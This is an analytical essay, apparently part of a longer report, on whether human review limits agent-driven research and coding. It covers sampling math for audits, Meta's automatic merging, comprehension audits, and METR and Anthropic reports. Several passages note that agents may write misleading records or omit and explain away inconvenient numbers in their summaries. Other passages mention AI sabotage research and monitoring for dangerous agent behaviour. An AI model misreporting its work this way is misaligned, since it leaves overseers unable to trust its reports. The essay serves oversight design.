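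To distinguish the two cases, a company could give an AI reviewer to some teams, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Comparing PRs within one team would miss any increase in submissions. The company would record all the human minutes spent on each change, including judging findings and making later repairs. To count the errors that get through, it would plant some and follow accepted changes for several months. If the teams with the AI reviewer need fewer human minutes for each correct change and let through no more errors, AI review has raised the limit. If they spend the time saved on reading on judging findings instead, the limit has moved from reading to judging. If they save time but let more errors through, they have lowered their standard.

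Letting an AI reviewer approve changes on its own requires a separate test, because mistakes may stay hidden when nobody reads the changes. People would have to audit a random sample of what it approved. *Counting the Bandages* proposes a sample size of three divided by the highest acceptable error rate. If a team can tolerate errors in 1% of a given kind of change, it would need about 300 audits of that kind with no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, 300 clean audits would happen by chance only about 5% of the time.

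## Choosing what a person must read

If a researcher's agents finish 20 pieces of work a day and she has three hours for review, she can give each piece nine minutes. At 400 lines an hour, the pace Smart Bear recommends, she could read 60 lines of each. That is too little for a change to the code that scores all her experiments, and more than a throwaway graph needs. She will do better if she decides beforehand what to read closely and what to leave unread.

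### Sorting a day's output

For each output, the researcher considers how much harm an undetected error would do, how easily she could undo it, and whether an independent check exists. In research, the harm depends mostly on how many later results rely on the output. Fixing a wrong graph takes a minute, but undoing the effects of faulty data may take weeks if models have been trained on it. A check is independent if it can expose the error without relying on the agent's account of the work. Examples are a test written from the researcher's instruction and a published result that the code should reproduce.

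She reads an output in full if an error would do serious harm and she has no independent check. If a check covers some of the possible errors, she reads the parts it doesn't cover. When she has many similar outputs and an error in any one of them would do little harm, she reads a random sample. She leaves an output unread if nobody relies on it, and labels it as unreviewed so that nobody starts to. An illustrative day might look like this:

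| Output | Harm from an error | How to undo it | Independent check | Reading | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 changes to evaluation code | Every later comparison is wrong | Score weeks of experiments again | None | Full | 60 |
| 3 changes to the data pipeline | Models train on faulty data | Retrain them | A script that counts examples and finds duplicates | Partial | 45 |
| 5 plotting scripts | A graph misleads her | Redraw it | The table of results | Random sample of 2 | 10 |
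| 1 exploratory run she wants to build on | Later experiments start from a false result | Repeat them | None | Full | 60 |
| 9 other exploratory runs | None while nobody relies on them | Delete them | None | None | 0 |
| Sorting all 20 | | | | | 5 |
| Total | | | | | 180 |

The script for the data pipeline would detect test examples that leaked into the training data, but it would miss a filter that removed the wrong examples, so she reads the filter. She gives the exploratory run the full hour of checks described earlier because she now wants to rely on it. She would also review a plotting script more closely if its graph were going into a paper, since leaving out failed runs can change the conclusion.

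A rough calculation shows why she should divide her reading time so unevenly. The average time saved by reading an output is the chance that it contains an error, times the chance that reading catches the error, times the time lost if it is missed. Suppose each output has a 10% chance of containing an error and reading catches 70% of errors. If a missed error in the evaluation code leads to 40 hours of repeated work, reading that code takes 30 minutes and saves an average of 0.1 × 0.7 × 40, or 2.8 hours. If a wrong graph wastes half an hour, reading the plotting script takes five minutes and saves about two. On these numbers, reading plotting scripts takes more time than it saves, but she still reads two a day to check whether the 10% estimate is right.

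Danjou recommends a similar division for software. He would automatically merge routine updates that pass their checks, spot-check changes that only reorganise code, and closely read only changes that alter behaviour, affect shared interfaces or are hard to reverse. This is a practitioner's opinion, and he offers no results to support it.

Partial reading works only if the researcher picks the right part. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an AI tool at Meta that ranks the parts of a change that most need human attention. In 208 changes with a known problem, the tool's top five findings included the location of a real defect only about 10% of the time, so someone who read only those parts would have missed most of the defects. The tool used Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models may do better.

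### What happened when Meta sorted changes by risk

Meta has used risk to decide which code changes can skip human review, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The system, RADAR, excludes sensitive code and then scores each remaining change with a machine-learning model that predicts whether it will cause a production incident. For changes by AI agents, usually only the safest 20% qualify, or the safest 50% if the agent was following a set of instructions that had led to no incidents and few reverts over 60 days. An AI reviewer then reads each qualifying change and sends it to a person if it finds any sign of risk. Changes that pass wait for a set time before merging, so that a person can still reject them.

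RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

RADAR takes only changes that already look safe, and these might have caused few incidents even with no review, so the figures don't establish that automatic review is as good as human review. The low incident rate does suggest that Meta can identify a large group of changes in which serious errors are rare, which is useful evidence for someone deciding what to leave unread. Meta also raised one cutoff from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety, but they give only overall figures and no statistical test.

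The effect on reviewers' time is less clear. The median time a change spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower with RADAR than with human review, but this is elapsed time rather than human effort. The paper also claims a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which is impossible as stated.

Meta saves more reading when a program makes the same kind of edit in many places by a fixed rule, because people approve the rule once instead of checking each edit. A researcher could likewise review one plotting script carefully and have her agents reuse it with new data.

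### How many random checks are enough

If a share *f* of outputs contains a failure, one randomly chosen output is free of failures with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them are all free of failures with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a chance *d* of finding at least one failure, the reviewer needs (1 − *f*)ⁿ to equal 1 − *d*, which gives

*n* = ln(1 − *d*)/ln(1 − *f*)

For a failure rate of 5% and a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, *n* is ln(0.1)/ln(0.95), or 44.9, so she needs 45 checks. The table rounds every answer up. The last three rows match Bodkin and colleagues' figures for audits.

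| Failure rate | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The earlier rule for auditing AI approvals, three divided by the acceptable error rate, is approximately this formula with *d* at 95%.

The formula holds only if failures are independent and the reviewer recognises every failure she reads. If she catches only 70% of them, a true rate of 5% looks like 3.5%, and she needs 65 checks instead of 45. The formula also requires a large supply of outputs. If exactly one of today's 20 outputs is wrong, she has to read 18 of them for a 90% chance of finding it. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to catch a particular error, but a good way to learn over time how often errors occur. If she checks two plotting scripts a day, she reaches 45 checks in 23 working days.

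When failures are rare, a reviewer can find them much faster by looking where they are most likely. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose that, on average, 10 in every 1,000 changes would cause an incident. The score flags 100 of the 1,000, including 6 of the 10 harmful ones, so 6% of flagged changes would cause an incident, compared with 1% of all changes. For a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, the reviewer must read 38 flagged changes or 230 changes chosen at random.

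The other 4 harmful changes are among the 900 that the score did not flag. If she never reads any of those 900, she can't discover that the score misses a certain kind of error, and a score based on past incidents is likely to miss new kinds. She also can't estimate the overall failure rate, because the 6% applies only to the flagged changes. And if people know exactly what triggers a review, they can arrange their work to avoid it. So some of her checks should stay random, even though most of the random ones will find nothing.

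### Auditing what people understand

Sampling outputs can reveal errors but not whether the people in charge still understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test this directly in AI laboratories. An auditor, preferably from outside the company, picks a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model trains. It may include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. The auditor then questions the people who directed the work and accepted its results.

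The meeting resembles a thesis defence. It comes at short notice and lasts up to about ninety minutes. The contributors can use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers. They must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process they followed, and know the findings and the analysis well. At least one of them must be able to answer each important question. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since researchers in the field often don't know.

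In the training example, the auditor might ask how often each kind of job measured its error. A researcher who had approved the script without reading it might not know. But the audits can't replace checks on the results, because a researcher who understood her experiment and drew the wrong conclusion from it could still pass. Under the proposal, errors of scientific judgment don't count as failures of comprehension.

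The team passes, passes conditionally or fails. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas, or gaps left by an expert who has moved on, and sets a deadline for closing them. A team with a significant gap in an important component fails. It must then pause development of the contribution, and the company must pause the release of any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditor verifies that the team has closed the gap. An appeal does not lift the pause. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases.

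This proposal has no trial results yet. Bodkin and colleagues plan a pilot of at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one contribution in ten would fail. They estimate the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, excluding training and setting up access. That is roughly 52 hours per audit. A large laboratory could spend that much time on its most important work, but a small research group could not. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, suggests a simpler practice, also without outcome data. A team periodically reads parts of its agent-written code together, to make sure that everyone understands the system rather than to find bugs.

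Contributors might try to pass by studying the code just before the meeting. The short notice makes this harder. Auditors can also ask follow-up questions and look for records showing that the team understood the work when it approved it. But agents can write convincing records too, so auditors have to rely mainly on their questions. The proposal forbids punishing individuals, which reduces the temptation to cheat, but a team facing a paused release would still have a strong reason to hide what it doesn't know.

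The pause is also the part laboratories have most reason to resist, since their competitors would keep working. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition could gradually weaken the audits. They are somewhat encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. But those commitments don't include testing what staff understand, and giving evaluators access is a much smaller concession than giving them the power to stop a release. The pilot would not include a binding pause, so even a successful one would not show whether laboratories would accept it. If the audit found few gaps in staff understanding, the pilot also couldn't show whether there were few gaps or the audit had missed them.

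### Spending less time on each output

A reviewer can also get through more outputs in her three hours by making each one quicker to review. Newman and colleagues asked developers which strategies other than AI review they had used or seen, and which two of those had helped most. The last column of the table shows the share who picked a strategy as one of the two most helpful, divided by the share who had used or seen it.

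| Strategy | Had used or seen it | Ranked it in their top two | Approximate share of those with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 65% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% | 71% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 47% |
| Management encourages review | 27% | 16% | 58% |
| PRs must be ready before a review request | 41% | 15% | 36% |
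| The system blocks PRs above a certain size | 18% | 11% | 60% |

Self-review and statements of intent rank highest. Size limits rank much lower overall, but perhaps only because few respondents had experienced them. The last column is a rough guide, since someone who had seen only two strategies could choose both. Newman and colleagues also asked how reviewers divide their attention. Being selective within a PR, spending more time on review, covering a smaller part of the code and judging risk all ranked near the top, but the results were too uncertain to put them in order. All of these results are opinions about what helps, not measurements of time saved or errors caught.

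Some outcome data on self-review come from a tool that Maddila and colleagues tested at Meta. If the tool found good signs in a change, its author could review it, vouch for it and merge it without waiting for a colleague. The company attributed no defects to these changes, and Maddila and colleagues conclude that authors can review their own AI-written code without sacrificing quality. But 0.33% of the self-reviewed changes were later reverted, compared with 0.17% of standard ones. Reverts are so rare that this difference could be chance unless the number of changes was large, but it is still a reason to doubt the conclusion. Newman and colleagues' respondents also favoured a different approach, in which the author's check precedes a colleague's review rather than replacing it.

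An extra check by the author can increase total human work. Suppose three in ten PRs need a second round of review that takes 15 minutes. If a ten-minute check by the author prevented every second round, the reviewer would save an average of 4.5 minutes per PR and the author would spend 10. The extra check is worthwhile if the reviewer's time is the limit, or if the author needs to understand the code anyway. A researcher who works alone supervises the agent that writes the code and also reviews the code herself, so she gains only if the agent does the first check.

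A statement of intent and evidence saves her from reconstructing what the agent was trying to do. It should give the purpose of the change, the files with the main result, the number of runs and anything the agent did not check. In the training example, a line stating that the gentle jobs measured their error 30 times and the others 6 times would have exposed the mistake in seconds. A script should take such numbers from the logs, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may leave them out or explain them away.

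Meta's tool checks whether a code change does what the developer wanted. One AI system infers the developer's intent from the conversation with the coding agent. Another describes what the code changes do, without seeing the agent's summary. A third compares the two and scores the mismatch from 0, for a perfect match, to 100. Maddila and colleagues examined 193 pairs of successive versions of a change. Developers who saw the score reduced the mismatch by 5.76 points more than developers who did not. However, developers chose whether to use the new interface, so the more careful ones may have chosen it, and one of the two statistical tests fell just short of significance. The study also did not measure whether reviewers spent less time.

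The studies described earlier indirectly support smaller changes, because reviewers caught fewer defects per line in large changes and large changes had more conflicts. But splitting a change does not reduce the number of lines. Suppose every review takes 5 minutes to start and the reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. One change of 600 lines then takes 95 minutes, and six changes of 100 lines take 120. She saves time only if the split separates risky code from routine code. If only one of the six changes affects the evaluation code, she can read that one in 20 minutes and read only a sample of the rest.

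Limits on unreviewed work stop agents from starting new tasks when too many finished ones are waiting for review. Suppose agents finish 12 outputs a day and a person reviews 8. After ten days, 40 are waiting and a new one will wait five days. If 3% of pairs conflict, as in the earlier example, those 40 outputs contain about 23 conflicts. With a limit of 8, an output waits about a day and the waiting outputs contain less than one conflict on average. The person reviews 8 a day in both cases, but with the limit she spends less time on conflicts and on remembering what each task was for. The agents produce less, but only by the amount nobody had time to review.

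This argument rests on arithmetic, not a measured result. Meta uses a related control, a daily cap of 10 to 2,000 changes for each set of agent instructions, but Adams and colleagues do not report its effect separately. A limit works better if it counts expected minutes of review instead of outputs, because people can stay under an output limit by having agents combine several tasks into one large change. Exploratory runs that nobody relies on needn't count towards the limit until someone wants to use their results.

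## Judging whether review is really the limit

Faster review helps only if review is limiting the work. A researcher with a backlog of finished runs may lack time to check them, or she may be giving her agents vague instructions that make every run slow to check. To find out, she can make one step easier for a while, keep the others the same, and see whether she accepts more work that is correct.

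### Easing one step at a time

To test whether review is the limit, a colleague could do half of the researcher's reviewing for a few weeks, to the same standard. To test whether computing power is the limit, the researcher could double the number of jobs her agents may run at once. In each period she would count the accepted outputs, and some weeks later she would audit a random sample of them to estimate how many were correct. Without the audit, she could mistake the effect of a lower standard of review for a real gain in output.

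The change has to have a large effect to show up within a few weeks. Suppose the researcher accepts 20 outputs in an average week, and the number varies by chance with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average. If the change raises her output by 20%, she needs 11 weeks of data from before it and 11 from after it for the difference to reach two standard deviations. If it doubles her output, one week before and one week after are usually enough.

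Easing one step at a time can also miss a limit that two steps share. If agents produce five changes a day and the researcher can review five, neither adding agents nor reviewing faster will increase output on its own. When no single change helps, she should try easing two steps together.

Instruction and review both take up the researcher's time. In the training example, she spent 15 minutes on the instruction and 60 on review. Saving ten minutes on either lets her complete the same number of extra runs, so the limit is her total time, of which review is the largest part.

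### Signs of other limits

| Possible limit | Sign | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Finished runs wait while she checks others | A colleague takes over half the review |
| Experiments and computing power | She and her agents both wait for jobs | More computing power, or smaller trial jobs |
| Instructions | Agents wait for tasks, or do the wrong task well | More time and detail for each instruction |
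| Choice of questions | Outputs pass review but nobody uses them | Fewer projects, chosen more carefully |
| Agents' reliability | Runs need rescuing or fail review | A better model, or smaller tasks |
| Other people | Reviewed work waits for data, access or comments | Earlier requests |

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports how people instructed the agent in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. A novice's instruction led to about five actions by the agent, and an expert's led to about 12. Sessions counted as verified successes only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate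 or higher.

These comparisons adjust for the kind of work and its estimated value, so experts did not do better just because they chose different tasks. But the model rated users' expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could have made its user look less expert.

Poor instructions can be mistaken for a shortage of review time. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents said they now spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. A reviewer has to decide what a change is for if the team didn't do so before the run.

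Choosing questions can become harder as agents improve. Anthropic reported in June that its staff had far more new ideas, tools and projects than they could pursue. It also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research session. It picked 129 moments from real sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. A separate Claude, shown how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of these cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. So a model may help a researcher who is stuck, but it would often make a good plan worse.

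OpenAI's records suggest that the limit is the agents' reliability. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed an intervention, which faster review afterwards wouldn't have prevented. However, OpenAI does not report how long the interventions took. They could range from a one-line answer to an hour of repairs, which might take longer than the review. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

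### Two projects with different limits

Suppose a researcher has 30 hours a week to direct agents. In her first project, six agents work on coding tasks that take about an hour each. For each task, she spends 5 minutes instructing an agent and 25 minutes reviewing its work, so she gets through 60 tasks a week. She rejects the one in five that are wrong, which leaves 48.

In her second project, each experiment trains a model for a week, and she has enough computing power to run two at a time. Each takes her one hour to plan and three to check. Again, one in five goes wrong, so she accepts an average of 1.6 a week. The table shows how many experiments she would accept each week after one change to either project. The figures are illustrative and assume she catches every error.

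| Change | Coding tasks accepted per week | Training experiments accepted per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 1.6 |
| Twice as many agents | 48 | 1.6 |
| Twice the computing power | 48 | 3.2 |
| Half the time per instruction or plan | 52 | 1.6 |
| Half the time per review, same standard | 82 | 1.6 |
| Errors in one run in ten instead of one in five | 54 | 1.8 |

Review is the main limit in the first project, although shorter instructions also help a little because writing them takes up some of the same hours. In the second project, faster review has no effect. The experiments take up only 8 of the researcher's 30 hours, and she could handle seven a week with enough computing power.

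She should instead use some of the spare time to review more. If she reads each training script before the week-long job begins and catches half of the errors that would spoil it, she accepts 1.8 experiments a week instead of 1.6. Catching a mistake beforehand takes her about an hour and avoids wasting a week of scarce computing time.

### A simulation with much stronger agents

In March 2026, METR published the results of a game meant to find out what would limit its researchers if they had much better agents. Thomas Kwa, who ran it, had one manager and two researchers play themselves for two simulated days, with their real priorities. They pretended that their agents could complete half of the well-defined tasks that take a skilled person 200 hours, and 80% of those that take 40 hours. The best real agents at the time could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours.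 Kwa decided how well the imaginary agents did on less clearly defined work.

Most players guessed that they had achieved three to five times as much as they would have with real agents. They spent much of their time reviewing the agents' work, trying to understand the results of tasks well within the agents' ability and checking for mistakes in tasks near the limit. One player, Nate Rush, assigned agents on the first day to improve METR's system for collecting data from people. By the second day he was fully occupied with understanding what his colleagues' agents had built.

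Players also struggled to set priorities. The agents could carry out an idea almost as fast as someone could describe it, so it made sense to pursue several at once, but this made the projects harder to keep organised. Agents could do about 200 hours of human work overnight, but only on tasks with a clear definition of success, so players had to plan ahead to have such a task ready each evening.

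Kwa expects waiting to matter even more over a whole project. He sketched a future METR paper on whether AI agents could jointly sabotage research. The project would take about 42 days, but the agents would work for only about eight hours, not counting the time to run the tests. The schedule includes ten days waiting for access to an unreleased model, ten days retraining public models and 14 days for an AI company to examine the findings before publication. Some of these periods overlap. Doing the agents' eight hours of work instantly would shorten the project by less than 1%, while cutting the company's examination from 14 days to seven would shorten it by 17%. The company's examination is also a kind of review, but METR can't speed it up by reading its agents' code faster.

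Tom Cunningham, another of the players, suggested that agents could reduce these delays by predicting colleagues' comments or the results of an experiment. Researchers could use the predictions to improve a draft and ask for real comments only when they expected to learn from them.

The players imagined their results, so the game could not measure how long real review takes or how many errors it misses. Kwa acknowledges that the estimate of three to five times may also be optimistic. The game is more useful for identifying likely limits. It suggests that review would compete with setting day-to-day priorities, while experiments and other people would determine when a project finished.

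### What AI laboratories disclose

In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it. Anthropic also reported that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

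About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. If each finished a run every hour and each run needed 15 minutes of review, 7,500 people would have to be reviewing at every moment, so people can't be giving each short run its own careful review. Some agents may be helpers that report to other agents, in which case one approval could cover many runs.

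Automatic monitoring at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic checks, and people see about 50 of the most urgent cases. The monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behaviour rather than ordinary mistakes, so these figures don't measure how much code or how many results people review.

Some OpenAI staff have described reading less code. Daniel Selsam said he barely looks at it. Bodkin and colleagues also quote a researcher who posts as roon and wrote that the team had no real choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read another's output, and that people were still reading the code "1-1.5 generations ago". Two people's remarks don't establish how common this practice is, but they suggest that reading no longer limits how much output some researchers use.

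OpenAI's report contains indirect evidence that computing power is a limit there. On 7 August, the company restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power used for training models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers evidently had other jobs ready to run. The figures don't show how valuable those jobs were, or whether anyone had time to check the results.

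These companies decide what to measure and publish, so outside estimates are useful. Epoch AI examined merged pull requests by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, whose code is public. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce each pull request without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate for a day's work exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the days on which someone contributed, up from 2% a year earlier. It was at least 12 hours on about 25% of those days.

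People can therefore get far more work merged in a day than they could write by hand. But the estimates are rough: for the median PR, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch treats them as an upper bound on the time saved, as METR did with its transcript-based estimates. The data also don't show how carefully anyone reviewed the code, or what limited output on the three-quarters of days below 12 hours.

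METR conducted the most detailed outside investigation, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though with great uncertainty.

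According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. If the polls were right, and 55% of the work went 12 times as fast while the rest did not speed up, the whole process would take half as long. The slow 45% might include review, experiments or both. This calculation is only an illustration, because progress on benchmarks and staff productivity are different quantities. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if staff did their work about five times as fast, while Anthropic's own estimate implies they would need a much larger speedup.

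METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this view. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check how much review limits progress. METR's conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's earlier statement that code review had become a bottleneck, since a bottleneck can slow progress without stopping it.

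### Organisations that stop reading the code

If one organisation can safely do without human review, review limits other organisations only because they choose to keep it. StrongDM has gone furthest towards dropping human review. Newman and colleagues quote one of its instructions to agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a series of steps by which companies adopt AI, and places Anthropic at step 3, moving towards step 4. In Bodkin and colleagues' summary, a company at step 3 relies on automatic reviews and on control over what the agents receive, and people handle only exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself and hundreds or thousands run at once, while people set the overall aims and still handle only exceptions.

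One engineer reportedly supervised agents that produced 535,496 lines of code in 11 days while porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Reading those lines at 400 an hour would take about 1,340 hours, or 167 eight-hour days. To read them all within the 11 days, even without sleeping, the engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines an hour. Even at half that speed, Smart Bear doubts that a reviewer is looking at the code at all.

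Engineers porting a program can skip much of this reading because the old program already defines what the new one should do. They can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. They can also use tests that people wrote for the old program, which don't reflect the agent's misunderstandings. These checks can still miss rare inputs, security flaws and problems that appear only under heavy use, so the speed of the port isn't evidence of its quality. Comparing the faults users reported in the months before and after the change would give better evidence.

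StrongDM's team was writing new software, so it had no old program to compare it with. According to Willison's account, the team wrote scenarios of what a user should be able to do, often kept them outside the code the agents worked on, and had AI judge whether the software satisfied them. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack, so agents could test the software thousands of times without affecting the real services. People still had to decide what the scenarios should cover.

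Some research tasks have an equally good check. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude speeds up a program that trains a small model, and the new version has to pass the same correctness checks as the old one. In April 2026, Mythos Preview sped it up by about 52 times on average. A researcher could check such a program by comparing its results with the original's instead of reading every line. She could check a new analysis program by using it to reproduce results she already trusts.

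A new finding has no such reference. She can't use the old training script to check whether a gentle start would help, because nobody has run that comparison before. Comparing with an old program also preserves its mistakes. If agents faithfully rewrote the flawed training script in another language, the new version would also measure the gentle jobs more often, and both would give the same wrong answer.

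### Whether skipping review produces more correct work

Defenders of human review can reply that skipping it removes a limit on accepted work but not on correct work. Whether they are right depends on what replaces the human reviewer. Suppose agents produce 100 changes a week, 80 of them correct, and a person has time to review 30 and catches 70% of the errors in those. The table compares her review with merging every change that passes a set of tests. It assumes that neither she nor the tests reject correct changes.

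| What gets merged | Correct changes | Wrong changes | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what she reviews and approves | 24 | 1.8 | 93% |
| Everything that passes tests that catch 70% of errors | 80 | 6 | 93% |
| Everything that passes tests that catch 14% of errors | 80 | 17.2 | 82% |

If the tests catch as many errors as she does, skipping review more than triples the amount of correct work without making the work less reliable. So the reply is wrong as a general rule, though it is stronger when the tests are poor, as they were when models tested their own faulty code and caught only 14% of faults. Even with tests that poor, skipping review means the team merges 56 more correct changes and about 15 more wrong ones. The team is better off unless a wrong change does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

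For routine software, that may be a good tradeoff. Few of the changes that Meta merged automatically caused incidents, and the revert rate stayed flat at the company He and colleagues studied. This evidence is limited, because Meta selected low-risk changes and many faults don't lead to a revert. Newman and colleagues also mention online criticism of the quality of code from agent-run software teams.

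Anthropic's own evidence suggests that automatic review is useful but incomplete. When the company checked its past code changes with a Claude reviewer, it estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. People had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would have been an improvement.

In research, one false finding can easily outweigh several correct ones because later experiments depend on it. Tests also tend to miss errors of judgment, such as those that led expert reviewers to reject both papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. A researcher who stops reading some kind of output can still use the random audits described earlier to find out how well whatever replaced that reading works.
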